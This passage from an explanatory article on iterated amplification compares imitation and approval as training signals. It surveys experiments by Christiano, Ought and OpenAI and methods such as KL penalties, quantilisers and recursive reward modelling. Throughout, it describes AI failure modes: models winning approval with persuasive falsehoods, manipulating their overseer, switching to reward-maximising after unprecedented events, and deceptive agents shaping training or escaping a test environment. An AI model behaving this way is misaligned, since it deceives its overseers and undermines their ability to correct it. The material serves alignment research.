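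A learned judge could also fail more seriously. In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reports an objection by Yudkowsky that resembles Krueger's worry about imitators. A model trained to predict a person might wrongly predict that the person approves of whatever maximises some quantity, and might end up killing its users. Scoring one step at a time doesn't prevent this, because a wrong prediction of approval can make the first step look good.

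### Imitation can be short-sighted too

Imitation usually has the protection that MONA adds to approval, because each training step treats the recorded answer as fixed. But M's replies also help H write later answers, so they influence what M will have to imitate. Hubinger points out that a non-myopic model might simplify its replies to make H easier to predict, even though this makes them less useful.

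In the earlier server example, the overseer's answers vary so much that even a perfect imitator has an average penalty of 0.90. If M's replies mentioned only the full disk, H might write the same short answer every time, and a perfect imitator's penalty would fall to zero. But H would no longer have the information needed to find the real fault.

Training that ignores later penalties doesn't reward M for avoiding them, but M may still come to care about them. Hubinger therefore distinguishes a myopic model, which chooses its output by a fixed standard such as closeness to HCH, from a model that chooses its output based on the consequences. He hopes that inspectors could verify myopia more easily than detect deception, since a model that ignores consequences has no reason to deceive anyone. Imitation gives inspectors a fixed standard to look for. Under approval, the standard is H's opinion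 after reading the answer, so even a model that looks only one step ahead has to consider its effect on H.

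## What did experiments on iterated amplification use, and what did they find?

The first experiment on iterated amplification used imitation to train a model on puzzles whose answers a computer can check. Later work with people moved towards approval. Ought asked people to break the task of judging answers into smaller parts, and OpenAI trained a model to summarise books, first by imitating human summaries and then by reinforcement learning on human comparisons.

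### Puzzles with a hand-written overseer

In each of the five puzzles Christiano and colleagues used in 2018, M received a large set of facts and had to answer questions about them. In one puzzle, the facts describe a permutation, a rule that rearranges a list of 64 items, and M had to work out where an item ends up after, say, 40 applications of the rule. A hand-written program played H and split this into two questions, which M answered: where does the item end up after 20 applications, and where does the result end up after 20 more? The facts directly supplied correct answers only to the most basic questions, such as where a single application sends an item.

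| Task | What M must find | How the program splits the question | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of a rule | Do half the applications, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | Find the two values it depends on, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the tree that contains a given point | Find a point nearer the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
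| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all strings that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

Following these splits all the way down would be slow, because applying the permutation forty times would take forty separate lookups. M had to learn to give the answer in one pass.

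M was a transformer that used six layers to process the facts and three more to answer questions about them. It could answer many questions after processing the facts once, which made training about ten times faster. The network that learned to predict how the program split questions received only questions and replies, not the full set of facts. Training started with puzzles of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever M matched at least 85% of its overseer's answers.

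As a comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained a model directly on the correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown" and used about twice the computation per question, because it had to generate its own answers during training. Amplification needed the 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program listed in the table, roughly a thousandth of the number of correct answers used in direct training. OpenAI described the goal as matching direct training, since amplification had less information. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more demonstrations of splitting, because predicting how a person splits a question may take a good language model.

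Errors built up from easier questions to harder ones. M was always slightly less accurate than its overseer. The overseer was slightly less accurate on hard questions than M was on the easier ones, because the overseer needed several correct replies from M at once. If M gets 99% of the easier questions right, an overseer that needs two independent replies gets about 98% of the hard ones right.

The shortest-path program also contains a small search, although the method as a whole is imitation. To find the first step of a path, the program takes one candidate from M and a second that is sometimes a random neighbour. It discards any candidate that isn't next to the starting point. If both remain, it uses M to estimate their distances to the destination and keeps the closer one. M is then trained to imitate that choice. Better paths come from this comparison, because the program has no other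 information about which paths are short. The program plays the role of the imitated human, so the search is part of the human's behaviour and covers only two candidates. It does no harm here because the facts determine which points are connected.

These results are good evidence that M can learn from an overseer that keeps changing and has no answer key. They don't help much in choosing between imitation and approval, because the design of the experiments excluded the main worry about each. The program can't be persuaded of anything, so an approval-seeker would have had less to exploit than it would with a person. The direct training had also shown that a network of this kind could learn the answers, so the overseer's answers never went beyond what M could learn.

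### People in place of the models

Language models in 2018 could not do open-ended reasoning, so Ought tested amplification with people in place of M's copies. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2023), which gave Ought a grant, describes the plan as running amplification "with humans as stand-ins for AI". Ought studied whether people could solve hard problems in small, mostly independent pieces, a question it calls factored cognition. Nobody trained a model on the results, so the exercises test the amplified overseer but not distillation.

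In the first experiments, people split up the task itself, as H does under imitation. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In nearly all of them, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time, and found the difficulty neither surprisingly low nor high. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and preferred limiting how many characters each person could read and write.

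In a looser experiment, each person worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next. In 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, participants solved 4. The result is weak evidence about splitting up the work, because some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either.

Ought also tried to train models to split questions. Its system, built on GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, broke a complex question into simpler ones, searched Google for each and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. On questions that ask for a numerical estimate, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, the model's splits matched the human ones 15% of the time. Ought called this weak initial evidence that the approach was promising. These results also show that real questions were much harder to split than the 2018 puzzles, where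 a model needed only thousands of examples to learn to predict the hand-written program.

### Why Ought switched to judging answers

According to Dai, Ought moved to splitting up the task of judging answers because a model cannot copy an overseer that has become more capable than it is. One of Ought's own reasons was similar. A judge ranks a model's imperfect copies of a demonstration, which the demonstration alone does not do.

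The other reasons were more practical. Experts, or models trained in the ordinary way, can already answer some questions well, and Ought saw no point in rebuilding those abilities out of small steps. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Splitting up any interesting task also produced extremely large trees of subquestions.

Judging an answer can require a much smaller tree than writing one, if someone can identify the subquestions that matter. A tree four levels deep in which every question has three subquestions contains 120 subquestions, and a person who has to write the final answer may need all of them. If two experts disagree about the answer, they may be able to point to the one subquestion at each level on which their disagreement depends, so the judge has to follow only four.

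In practice, the trees did not stay small on their own. In Ought's experiments, a judge had to choose between two experts' answers to a question about a music review. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few to cover the whole review. Both experts had read it, and one gave an honest answer while the other tried to get a plausible wrong answer accepted. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each one started a new round in which another judge had to choose between the two experts' replies. One tree ran for more than two months and never finished, after 22 people had worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions.

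Ought then had the experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede the rest to each other. This makes the smaller trees possible, but it depends on experts who know the whole text. In training, M would have to play the expert, and the judge would have to learn from M where an answer is weak. In Ought's game, an honest opponent points out the weaknesses. Plain approval-based amplification has no such opponent, so it relies on whatever H thinks to ask.

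Ought hoped participants would discover good strategies by playing to win, but they mostly found tricks that suited the rules of the game. In October 2019, Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

### Can people judge an argument one step at a time?

For its last experiment of this kind, Ought simplified the game. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert built an argument for it out of smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

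Ought (2020) analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 such arguments. With no argument at all, judges were at chance, so they were not relying on prior knowledge. For each depth, Ought then chose the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true:

| What judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
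|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Smaller claims as well, each with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Ought picked these settings after seeing the data, which biases the results upward. For the deepest arguments, three other plausible settings gave 67%, 59% and 55% accuracy. Ought could not tell whether the extra level helped, and judges disagreed widely about the same step.

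Under one setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made that clear, but no short quotation did. A judge who sees only what the argument's author selected has trouble noticing what is missing, and approval training would reward arguments that exploit this weakness. The false claims came from experts who knew they were false but had only a few quotations to work with, so a model trained over many rounds might be considerably better at misleading judges.

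Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. Ought had expected deployed systems to combine both ways of splitting work, but the experiments ended before anyone could train a model on either.

### Summarising whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human judgements to train GPT-3 models to summarise novels. Christiano was one of the team's managers. Labellers needed over 12 hours to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it, about 50 times as long as one small part of the task took. So a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book, usually three levels above the passages.

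At the higher levels, a labeller read summaries written by the best model so far and used them to write or judge the next summary, which makes the labeller an amplified overseer. Wu and colleagues describe the method as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task.

The model trained first on imitation and then on approval. It began by cloning summaries that labellers had written. Labellers then chose between pairs of the model's own summaries, and the model trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to those choices, with a KL divergence penalty to keep it close to the cloned version.

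Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary separately, so a summary of chapter one got no reward for making the higher-level summary built from it look better. They also found that reinforcement learning made the model repetitive. At one point it strongly favoured summaries that began by saying that a character "reflects". They therefore started each new round from the latest model trained by behavioural cloning rather than the best one trained by reinforcement learning.

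For the final test, labellers read 40 popular books from 2020, which the models had not seen, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, was clearly better after reinforcement learning than after cloning alone, while a model with 6 billion parameters gained less. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were still much worse than the human ones. Because the raters had read the whole book, they could tell an accurate summary from one that only sounded right, so their ratings are better evidence for approval as a training signal than ratings from a judge who can't check.

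In the cloned model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, for example, Obama "introduces Laura", who has breast cancer, with no explanation of who she is. The reinforced model's best summary covers his election, the Affordable Care Act and the killing of Osama bin Laden, but leaves out his life before the presidency.

### Copying against comparing, with the same labellers

The reinforced models had also learned from much more human data, so the whole-book ratings can't show which signal makes better use of a labeller's time. Wu and colleagues tested this separately on passages from the beginning of books. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model by cloning on different numbers of human summaries. They then continued training models that had seen only part of the summaries, using an equal number of comparisons by the same labellers.

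A written summary took about 6.5 minutes, including reading, and a comparison about 2.3 minutes when labellers compared three summaries of one passage. At those rates the labelling costs:

| Human summaries | Comparisons | Labelling time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | about 1,080 hours | |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | about 730 hours | About as good as 10,000 summaries |
| 20,000 | 0 | about 2,170 hours | |
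| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 1,470 hours | Clearly better than 20,000 summaries |

Early on, another human-written summary helps about as much as another comparison, but the comparison takes a third of the time. Later, more summaries add little to behavioral cloning, while more comparisons continue to help.

None of the projects described here trained two models from the same amplified overseer, one on imitation and one on approval. This test comes closest, but the labellers could read the original passage, a few hundred words, so they had hardly any help from the model beyond summaries of earlier pages. It also compared cloning followed by approval with cloning alone. Nobody trained a model on approval from the start, so the result supports adding approval to imitation more than replacing imitation with it.

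The task also suited approval as a training signal. A reader with the passage in front of them can catch a false sentence quickly, and one round of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty optimizes only weakly for approval. Stronger optimization against judges who couldn't see the passage could have given the opposite result.

### Where the summaries got worse

Summary quality fell at higher levels of the tree. Whole-book summaries were rated much lower than any single step, because each level added its own mistakes to those from the levels below. Labellers reported that the model confused characters, missed the point of the story and often produced a list of events.

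Some mistakes arose because the text was split into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Wu and colleagues told labellers to judge a summary only against the text it was made from. One level up, that text was the model's own summaries, so a labeller judging a summary would have had to accept the marriage proposal as fact, and a labeller writing a demonstration would have copied it. Imitation and approval therefore pass on this kind of error equally.

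Further training on passages also led, in general, to better-rated summaries one level above, as amplification predicts. Wu and colleagues did not measure this effect systematically.

Training on the higher levels did not help. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first summary above them did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues could not explain this, and couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck. One possible cause is that the training signal got noisier towards the top, because labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Another is that passages made up only about a third of the tasks in that stage of reinforcement learning, although they are the great majority of the work in summarising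 a book.

They also did not distill the whole task into a single model that could summarize a book in one pass, because the models could read only 2,048 tokens, or word pieces, at a time. The model therefore never had to copy an overseer that could do much more than it could, which is the situation where Christiano expected imitation to break down. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to use the lower-level summaries as help and check the book when something looked wrong, but the same limit meant the reward model could not have read enough of the book to follow their judgments.

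## How do later methods combine imitation and approval?

When Wu and colleagues trained their book summariser on approval, they penalised it for moving away from the version that had learned by imitation. Developers can adjust such a penalty to balance the two signals, from a heavy penalty that makes the model copy its overseer to one near zero that lets it maximise its rating.

### Approval with a price on straying

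Suppose developers first train an imitator that gives answer x with probability p₀(x). They then train a model to earn high ratings, r(x), without straying far from the imitator. If the model gives x with probability q(x), training maximises

J(q) = Σₓ q(x) · r(x) − β · KL(q‖p₀).

The number β sets how many rating points the formula subtracts for each unit of KL divergence. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the formula comes from control theory, and Ziegler and colleagues adopted it for language models in 2019. At β = 0, the formula no longer depends on the imitator.

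One can find the best q exactly. Writing out the KL divergence and moving everything inside one logarithm gives

J(q) = β · Σₓ q(x) · log( p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / q(x) ).

Let Z be the sum of p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) over all answers, and define

q*(x) = p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting q* into the formula for J gives

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖q*).

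The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals q*, so the best model is q*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same derivation line by line.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as an update of beliefs, where the imitator provides the starting belief about which answer to give and the ratings provide the evidence. The last formula also shows that approval with this penalty is a kind of imitation. The model learns to copy q*, an imaginary overseer who gives the imitator's answers but favours the highly rated ones, without anyone having to demonstrate what q* would write.

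For the four explanations of the server failure, let p₀ be a perfect copy of the overseer, with the ratings as before (7 for A, 8 for B, 3 for C and 9 for D):

| Setting | A (true) | B (true, fuller) | C (careless guess) | D (persuasive falsehood) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% | 30% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| β = 1 | 42.1% | 57.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 7.6 |
| β = 0.25 | 3.0% | 82.1% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.1 |
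| β = 0.1 | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 98.7% | 9.0 |
| Approval only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.0 |

At β = 1, the mixture gives a true answer 99.4% of the time, compared with 90% for the imitator and 0% for the approval-seeker. But the range of good settings is narrow. The imitator gives B 300 times as often as D, and D's extra rating point multiplies its odds against B by e^(1/β). D becomes more common than B once that factor exceeds 300, at β below about 0.18. The problem doesn't show up in the average rating, which keeps rising as β falls. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little guidance on choosing settings of this kind.

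Repeated rounds make the choice harder. If each round of amplification uses the previous round's model as its imitator and the ratings stay the same, each round multiplies in another factor of e^(r(x)/β), so k rounds at β give the same result as one round at β/k. Four rounds at β = 1 raise D to 15%, and ten raise it to 99%. Wu and colleagues avoided this build-up by starting each round of reinforcement learning from a cloned model. In full amplification, though, the next overseer's answers would still depend on replies from a model already shaped by approval.

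### How much does the penalty protect?

Korbak and colleagues think the KL penalty explains most of the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Without it, even with perfect ratings, a language model would end up producing only its top-rated texts, and its writing would become repetitive and less fluent. Methods that minimise a KL divergence from a target without any reinforcement learning have given similar results, which suggests to them that closeness to the target matters more than maximising reward. They accept that variety matters less when a user wants one best answer, although a model that spreads its probability over several answers also shows how unsure it is.

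Their analysis distinguishes the mistake of choosing a bad target from that of failing to reach a good one in training. D is a mistake of the first kind, since even perfect training produces it at β = 0.1. The second kind is also common. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), many of the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, including PPO and GRPO, only approximate this objective.

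The penalty may also offer little benefit over stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with ending training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. At the same distance, a penalised model earned a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one, but not a higher true score.

A small error in the imitator can become a large one in the trained model. Suppose the overseer would never write D, but the imitator gives it one time in a thousand because its training data did not rule it out. The imitator is still an almost perfect copy, since KL(overseer‖imitator) is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. But with β at 0.25, the trained model gives D 15% of the time, and KL(trained model‖overseer) is infinite. Cohen and colleagues point out that training an imitator normally guarantees only that KL(overseer‖imitator)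 is small.

They also prove a more worrying result about an ideal imitator that considers every program consistent with its data and favours shorter ones. For any program that predicts the human demonstrators well, there is another that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens and then pursues the highest reward. If this change makes the program Δ bits longer, the imitator initially gives the second program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first, and no data from before the event can distinguish them. A reinforcement learner can therefore wait for such an event and switch to maximising reward with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ · ln 2, however well the demonstrators behaved.

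For Δ = 20 the divergence is 13.9, a penalty of about 14 rating points at β = 1. The penalty counts divergence over the agent's whole life, so an agent that gains an extra point on each of the next thousand steps easily makes up for it. More human data hardly helps. It makes the simplest unprecedented event more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

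Amplification that scores each answer separately should be less exposed. If M starts every question afresh, the penalty applies again to each one, and with ratings from 0 to 10, no single answer could offset a 14-point penalty. At β = 0.25, the penalty falls to 3.5 points and the protection is much weaker.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model, Mixtral, by reinforcement learning with a penalty that kept it close to its original predictive version. The predictor still gave some probability to simple behaviour, and the trained model exploited this. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

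Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but using the cautious imitator from *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which asks for help when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. If this imitator gives D zero probability, q* does too, whatever D's rating. Limiting the total amount of probability that may move would be worse, since an agent allowed to move a tenth of it could, one time in ten, give an answer the overseer never gives. Cohen and colleagues could not test their proposal because an exact version takes too much computation to run.

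### Quantilisers

With a KL penalty, a high enough rating can still make almost any answer likely. The quantiliser that Dai suggested prevents this by sampling from the best-rated fraction f of an imitator's answers, so no answer becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the imitator. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design in 2015 for agents whose goals leave out something their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

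Because a quantiliser makes no answer more than 1/f times as likely as the imitator does, it causes on average at most 1/f times as much of any kind of harm, even a kind the ratings leave out. Taylor showed that no agent with this guarantee can earn a higher expected rating. An agent that made some answer more than 1/f times as likely would break the guarantee if only that answer did harm. The best it can do is give the top-rated answers as much extra probability as the limit allows.

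With the four answers, a quantiliser that samples from the top half gives D 0.2% of the time. Sampling from the top tenth gives D 1% of the time, the top hundredth 10% and the top thousandth 100%. If a faulty reward model rates D at 15 instead of 9, the penalised model at β = 1 gives D about two times in three, while the top-tenth quantiliser still gives it 1% of the time, because D was already ranked first. The quantiliser is cruder, though, because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. If D's rating were only 8.01, just above B's, the penalised model would give D 0.2% of the time and the top-tenth quantiliser would still give it 1%.

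The guarantee is only useful if harmful answers are rare to begin with. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) includes this as an explicit condition, under which people may forget to mark down some failures but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. The overseer in the example blames a power cut 9.9% of the time. If the ratings mistakenly ranked that guess highest, the top-tenth quantiliser would give it 99% of the time.

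Many small decisions can also add up to a large one. Taylor imagines a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. An imitator would be equally likely to do either. Another computer records a million trades as zeros and ones, then runs the record as a program. Each trade would be at most twice as likely as in the imitator, but the full record could be the code for a hostile AI. The same problem can arise in amplification, which produces many answers for each question. If seven answers in a tree each come from a top-tenth quantiliser, a particular combination of them can become ten million times as likely as in the imitator. Developers could quantilise the whole tree at once, but they would then have to sample and rate whole trees. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

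### Choosing the signal for each question

Within amplification, Saunders wanted to choose between imitation and approval for each question. His 2019 post, published as William_S, begins with a puzzle about an agent that plays an Atari game. Suppose imitative amplification learns to judge how good each move is, and a reinforcement learner trains on those judgements. The learner gets better at the game, but that doesn't obviously improve the judgements, so progress seems to stop there.

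His solution was to train both signals into one system:

| Question | How M learns to answer it |
|---|---|
| What is a good action in this situation? | Approval: pick the action that gets the best judgement |
| How good is this action? | Imitation: copy an overseer who first asks what the action will lead to |
| What is the most useful information about the action's consequences? | Approval: give the information that the overseer finds most useful |

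Better information leads to better judgements, which train a better player. M could also learn to explain its judgements, and the overseer would rate the explanations.

The imitated judgement depends on information that M has learned to make seem useful, such as the false report of a login in the server example, so using imitation for the middle question doesn't protect it from approval-seeking in the question below. Saunders had a related worry that a series of updates could take the system far from the people who first taught it, and he thought developers might want to limit this drift. He was most optimistic about mixtures of imitation and approval for getting tasks done, but still found the purely imitative version useful for reasoning about safety.

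### Imitate first, or imitate last

Hubinger argued for trying imitation first, but he also listed hybrids in case it proved too weak. One is to train a model to imitate HCH, then train a second model to maximise the first one's approval. Only imitated humans sit below the second model, so no model trained for approval can give H a false reply about the logs. The second model can still write a persuasive answer itself, and it trains against a fixed judge whose errors it can learn. Hubinger also suggested using the HCH imitator as the judge in a debate.

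Another of his hybrids changes distillation by using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from the amplified overseer's answers, then training M to maximise that reward. The result would no longer be HCH, but it would also not depend on anyone's approval of M's answers. The robot that can only stack blocks slowly would do well under this method if the inferred goal were right. Christiano's doubts about inferring goals from behaviour apply fully here.

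In his 2020 overview, Hubinger described a third hybrid, which adds an external reward. M learns to imitate Amp(M) and is also rewarded when H does well on a scored task using M's answers. Developers can shift the balance during training. If they end with imitation alone, the limit is HCH, and if they end with the reward alone, it is whatever behaviour scores best in that environment. They could also let M pursue the reward while staying within a fixed distance of HCH, which is another form of the KL-penalised objective. Hubinger thought the safety of this option would depend on how the distance is measured and whether HCH remains safe after small changes.

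If reinforcement learning teaches M to find a fault that HCH can't find, finishing with imitation trains M to stop finding it. The reward therefore helps only if practising the task also makes M better at imitating HCH. Hubinger suggested tasks such as debate or winning human approval for this purpose. He expected the reward to teach M to explain things clearly to H, but recognized that it could also teach M to trick H.

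A fourth proposal uses reinforcement learning to train a separate agent on the task, while M learns both to imitate Amp(M) and to help H predict what the agent will do. Developers then discard the agent and release only M. If H can predict the agent's every action with M's help, H can also match its performance. M's training stays short-sighted because it rewards only accurate predictions. But the agent exists during training, and Hubinger warned that a capable, deceptive agent could choose its actions to influence what M learns, or could escape its test environment.

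### Recursive reward modelling

Christiano was not the only researcher to arrive at training with assisted judges. Reward modelling trains an agent on a reward model learned from a person's feedback. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed applying the method to itself:

1. Train a first agent on tasks that a person can judge alone.
2. Let that agent help the person judge a second agent on a harder task.
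3. Let the second agent help to judge a third, and continue in this way.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading whole novels to rate them would take people far too long, so other agents help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing the book, and developers can train agents for them with reward modeling too.

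The scheme assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this fails for a yes-or-no question, where judging the answer is as hard as finding it, but they expect it to hold if the user also asks for an explanation. The person must also divide the judging so that the parts cover everything that needs to be judged. If nobody checks the novel's dialogue, for instance, training may change it in any way that raises the other scores. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the judging and another look for what the division leaves out. They leave open whether the first agents' errors grow along the chain or training can correct them.

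Leike and colleagues described their method as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. Christiano agreed that it fits his framework, which requires only some way to strengthen an agent and some way to train a fast agent from the stronger one. As far as he knew, they had reached the idea mostly independently. He did not count debate as an instance of the framework, though he expected debate and amplification to either both work or both fail.

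Recursive reward modelling is closer to approval-based amplification than to the imitative version, but its agents can pursue reward over a long series of actions, whereas approval-based amplification rates an agent on a single answer. Hubinger thought this could teach agents long-term strategies that one-step approval would never reward. He warned that agents in the tree might prefer different final outcomes and compete to control the result. Rewarding agents over many steps also gives up the protection against multi-step cheating that MONA demonstrated.

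Imitation can still help at the start of training. Leike and colleagues expected people to teach reward models through demonstrations as well as comparisons, beginning with whichever forms of feedback the models could already interpret. They also wanted people to keep giving feedback throughout training, because game-playing agents had learned to exploit reward models that no longer changed.

### Revising, then judging

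Cohen and colleagues name ChatGPT as the most prominent example of approval training with a penalty that keeps the model close to an imitator. ChatGPT's training resembles amplification only loosely, because the imitator learned from ordinary human text and the ratings came from people rather than from an overseer assisted by copies of the model.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is closer to iterated amplification because the model helps to supervise itself. Its first stage is imitation. The model answers a request that invites a harmful reply, criticises its answer using a principle from a written list called the constitution, and writes a revised answer. Engineers then fine-tune the model to give the revised answers directly.

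The second stage uses approval. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. A reward model learns from these choices and from human comparisons of how helpful answers are. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model to train the fine-tuned model.

The first stage looks like one small step of imitative amplification. Several passes of the model produce a better answer than one pass, and training teaches the model to produce that answer in a single pass. But the written principles replace H, so nobody decides which subquestions to ask about a particular answer, and the method does not build a tree of helpers over many rounds. The critic also shares the model's blind spots, so if the model believes D, it will probably keep D when it revises and prefer D when it judges.

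### Training on the best-rated answers

Developers can also use approval without the policy gradient. They draw several answers from a model, keep the one that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the model on it. Meta ran several rounds of this procedure on Llama 2, a 2023 language model, before using reinforcement learning. Saunders's update, which Shah said was not really imitation, works the same way with Amp(M) in place of the reward model.

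A weighted version leads to exactly the same target as the KL penalty, a link that *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* also draws. Take answers from the imitator, weight each one by e^(r(x)/β), and train on them as if they were demonstrations. On average this maximises

Σₓ p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) · log q(x) = Z · Σₓ q*(x) · log q(x),

which is highest when q = q*. Training therefore minimises KL(q*‖q), while reinforcement learning with a penalty minimises KL(q‖q*). If the model can match q* exactly, the two methods agree. If it can't, the weighted method tends to spread the model over everything q* might say, and the penalised method tends to concentrate it on a few answers.

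The number of samples matters too. At β = 0.1, q* gives D 99% of the time, but a set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of not containing D. A model trained on a set without D would learn to give B. With 10,000 answers, D would appear about ten times and carry nearly all the weight. Keeping the best of n answers makes any answer at most n times as likely, much as a quantiliser does, provided that every round draws its answers from the same model.

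In Llama 2, the scores came from a reward model that had learned from the comparisons of unaided people, not of an amplified overseer.

### Distilling a teacher by reinforcement learning

In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes answers, and training scores each one by how likely a larger teacher model would have been to write it. Alibaba's Qwen team used this method in 2025 for the smaller models in its Qwen3 series.

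Write q for the student and p for the teacher. Training minimises KL(q‖p), which is the same as maximising

−KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) · log p(x) − Σₓ q(x) · log q(x).

The first sum is the student's average reward if the reward for each answer is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it. The second is the entropy of the student's answers, so it acts as a bonus for variety. On-policy distillation is therefore reinforcement learning whose goal is imitation.

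If the overseer in the server example were the teacher, A would earn −0.5, B −1.2, C −2.3 and D −6.9. Without the entropy bonus, the student would always give A, the teacher's most common answer. With the bonus, the student does best by giving each answer as often as the teacher does.

The reward also comes word by word, because log p(x) is a sum over the words of the answer. If the student begins "An intruder", the teacher's low probability for those words lowers the score at that point, which identifies where the answer went wrong. Cloning doesn't teach the student how to continue after a bad start of its own, because the teacher rarely makes that start.

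If ratings are added to this reward, the student maximises r(x) + β · log p(x), plus β times its entropy. This is the same as maximising J, the objective between imitation and approval, with the teacher as p₀.

Amplification can't use the method directly, because H can write or judge an answer but can't state the probability of every word M might have written. Developers would first have to train a large model to imitate Amp(M) and then use that model as the teacher. The teacher would pass on its errors, including any small probability it gives to answers H would never write. Minimising KL(q‖p) also causes a problem when the student is too small to copy the teacher. It would teach the small M in the configuration example to admit failure every time, although the overseer would rate a partial answer higher. Ratings would help there if β were low enough to let M give an answer the teacher almost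 never gives.
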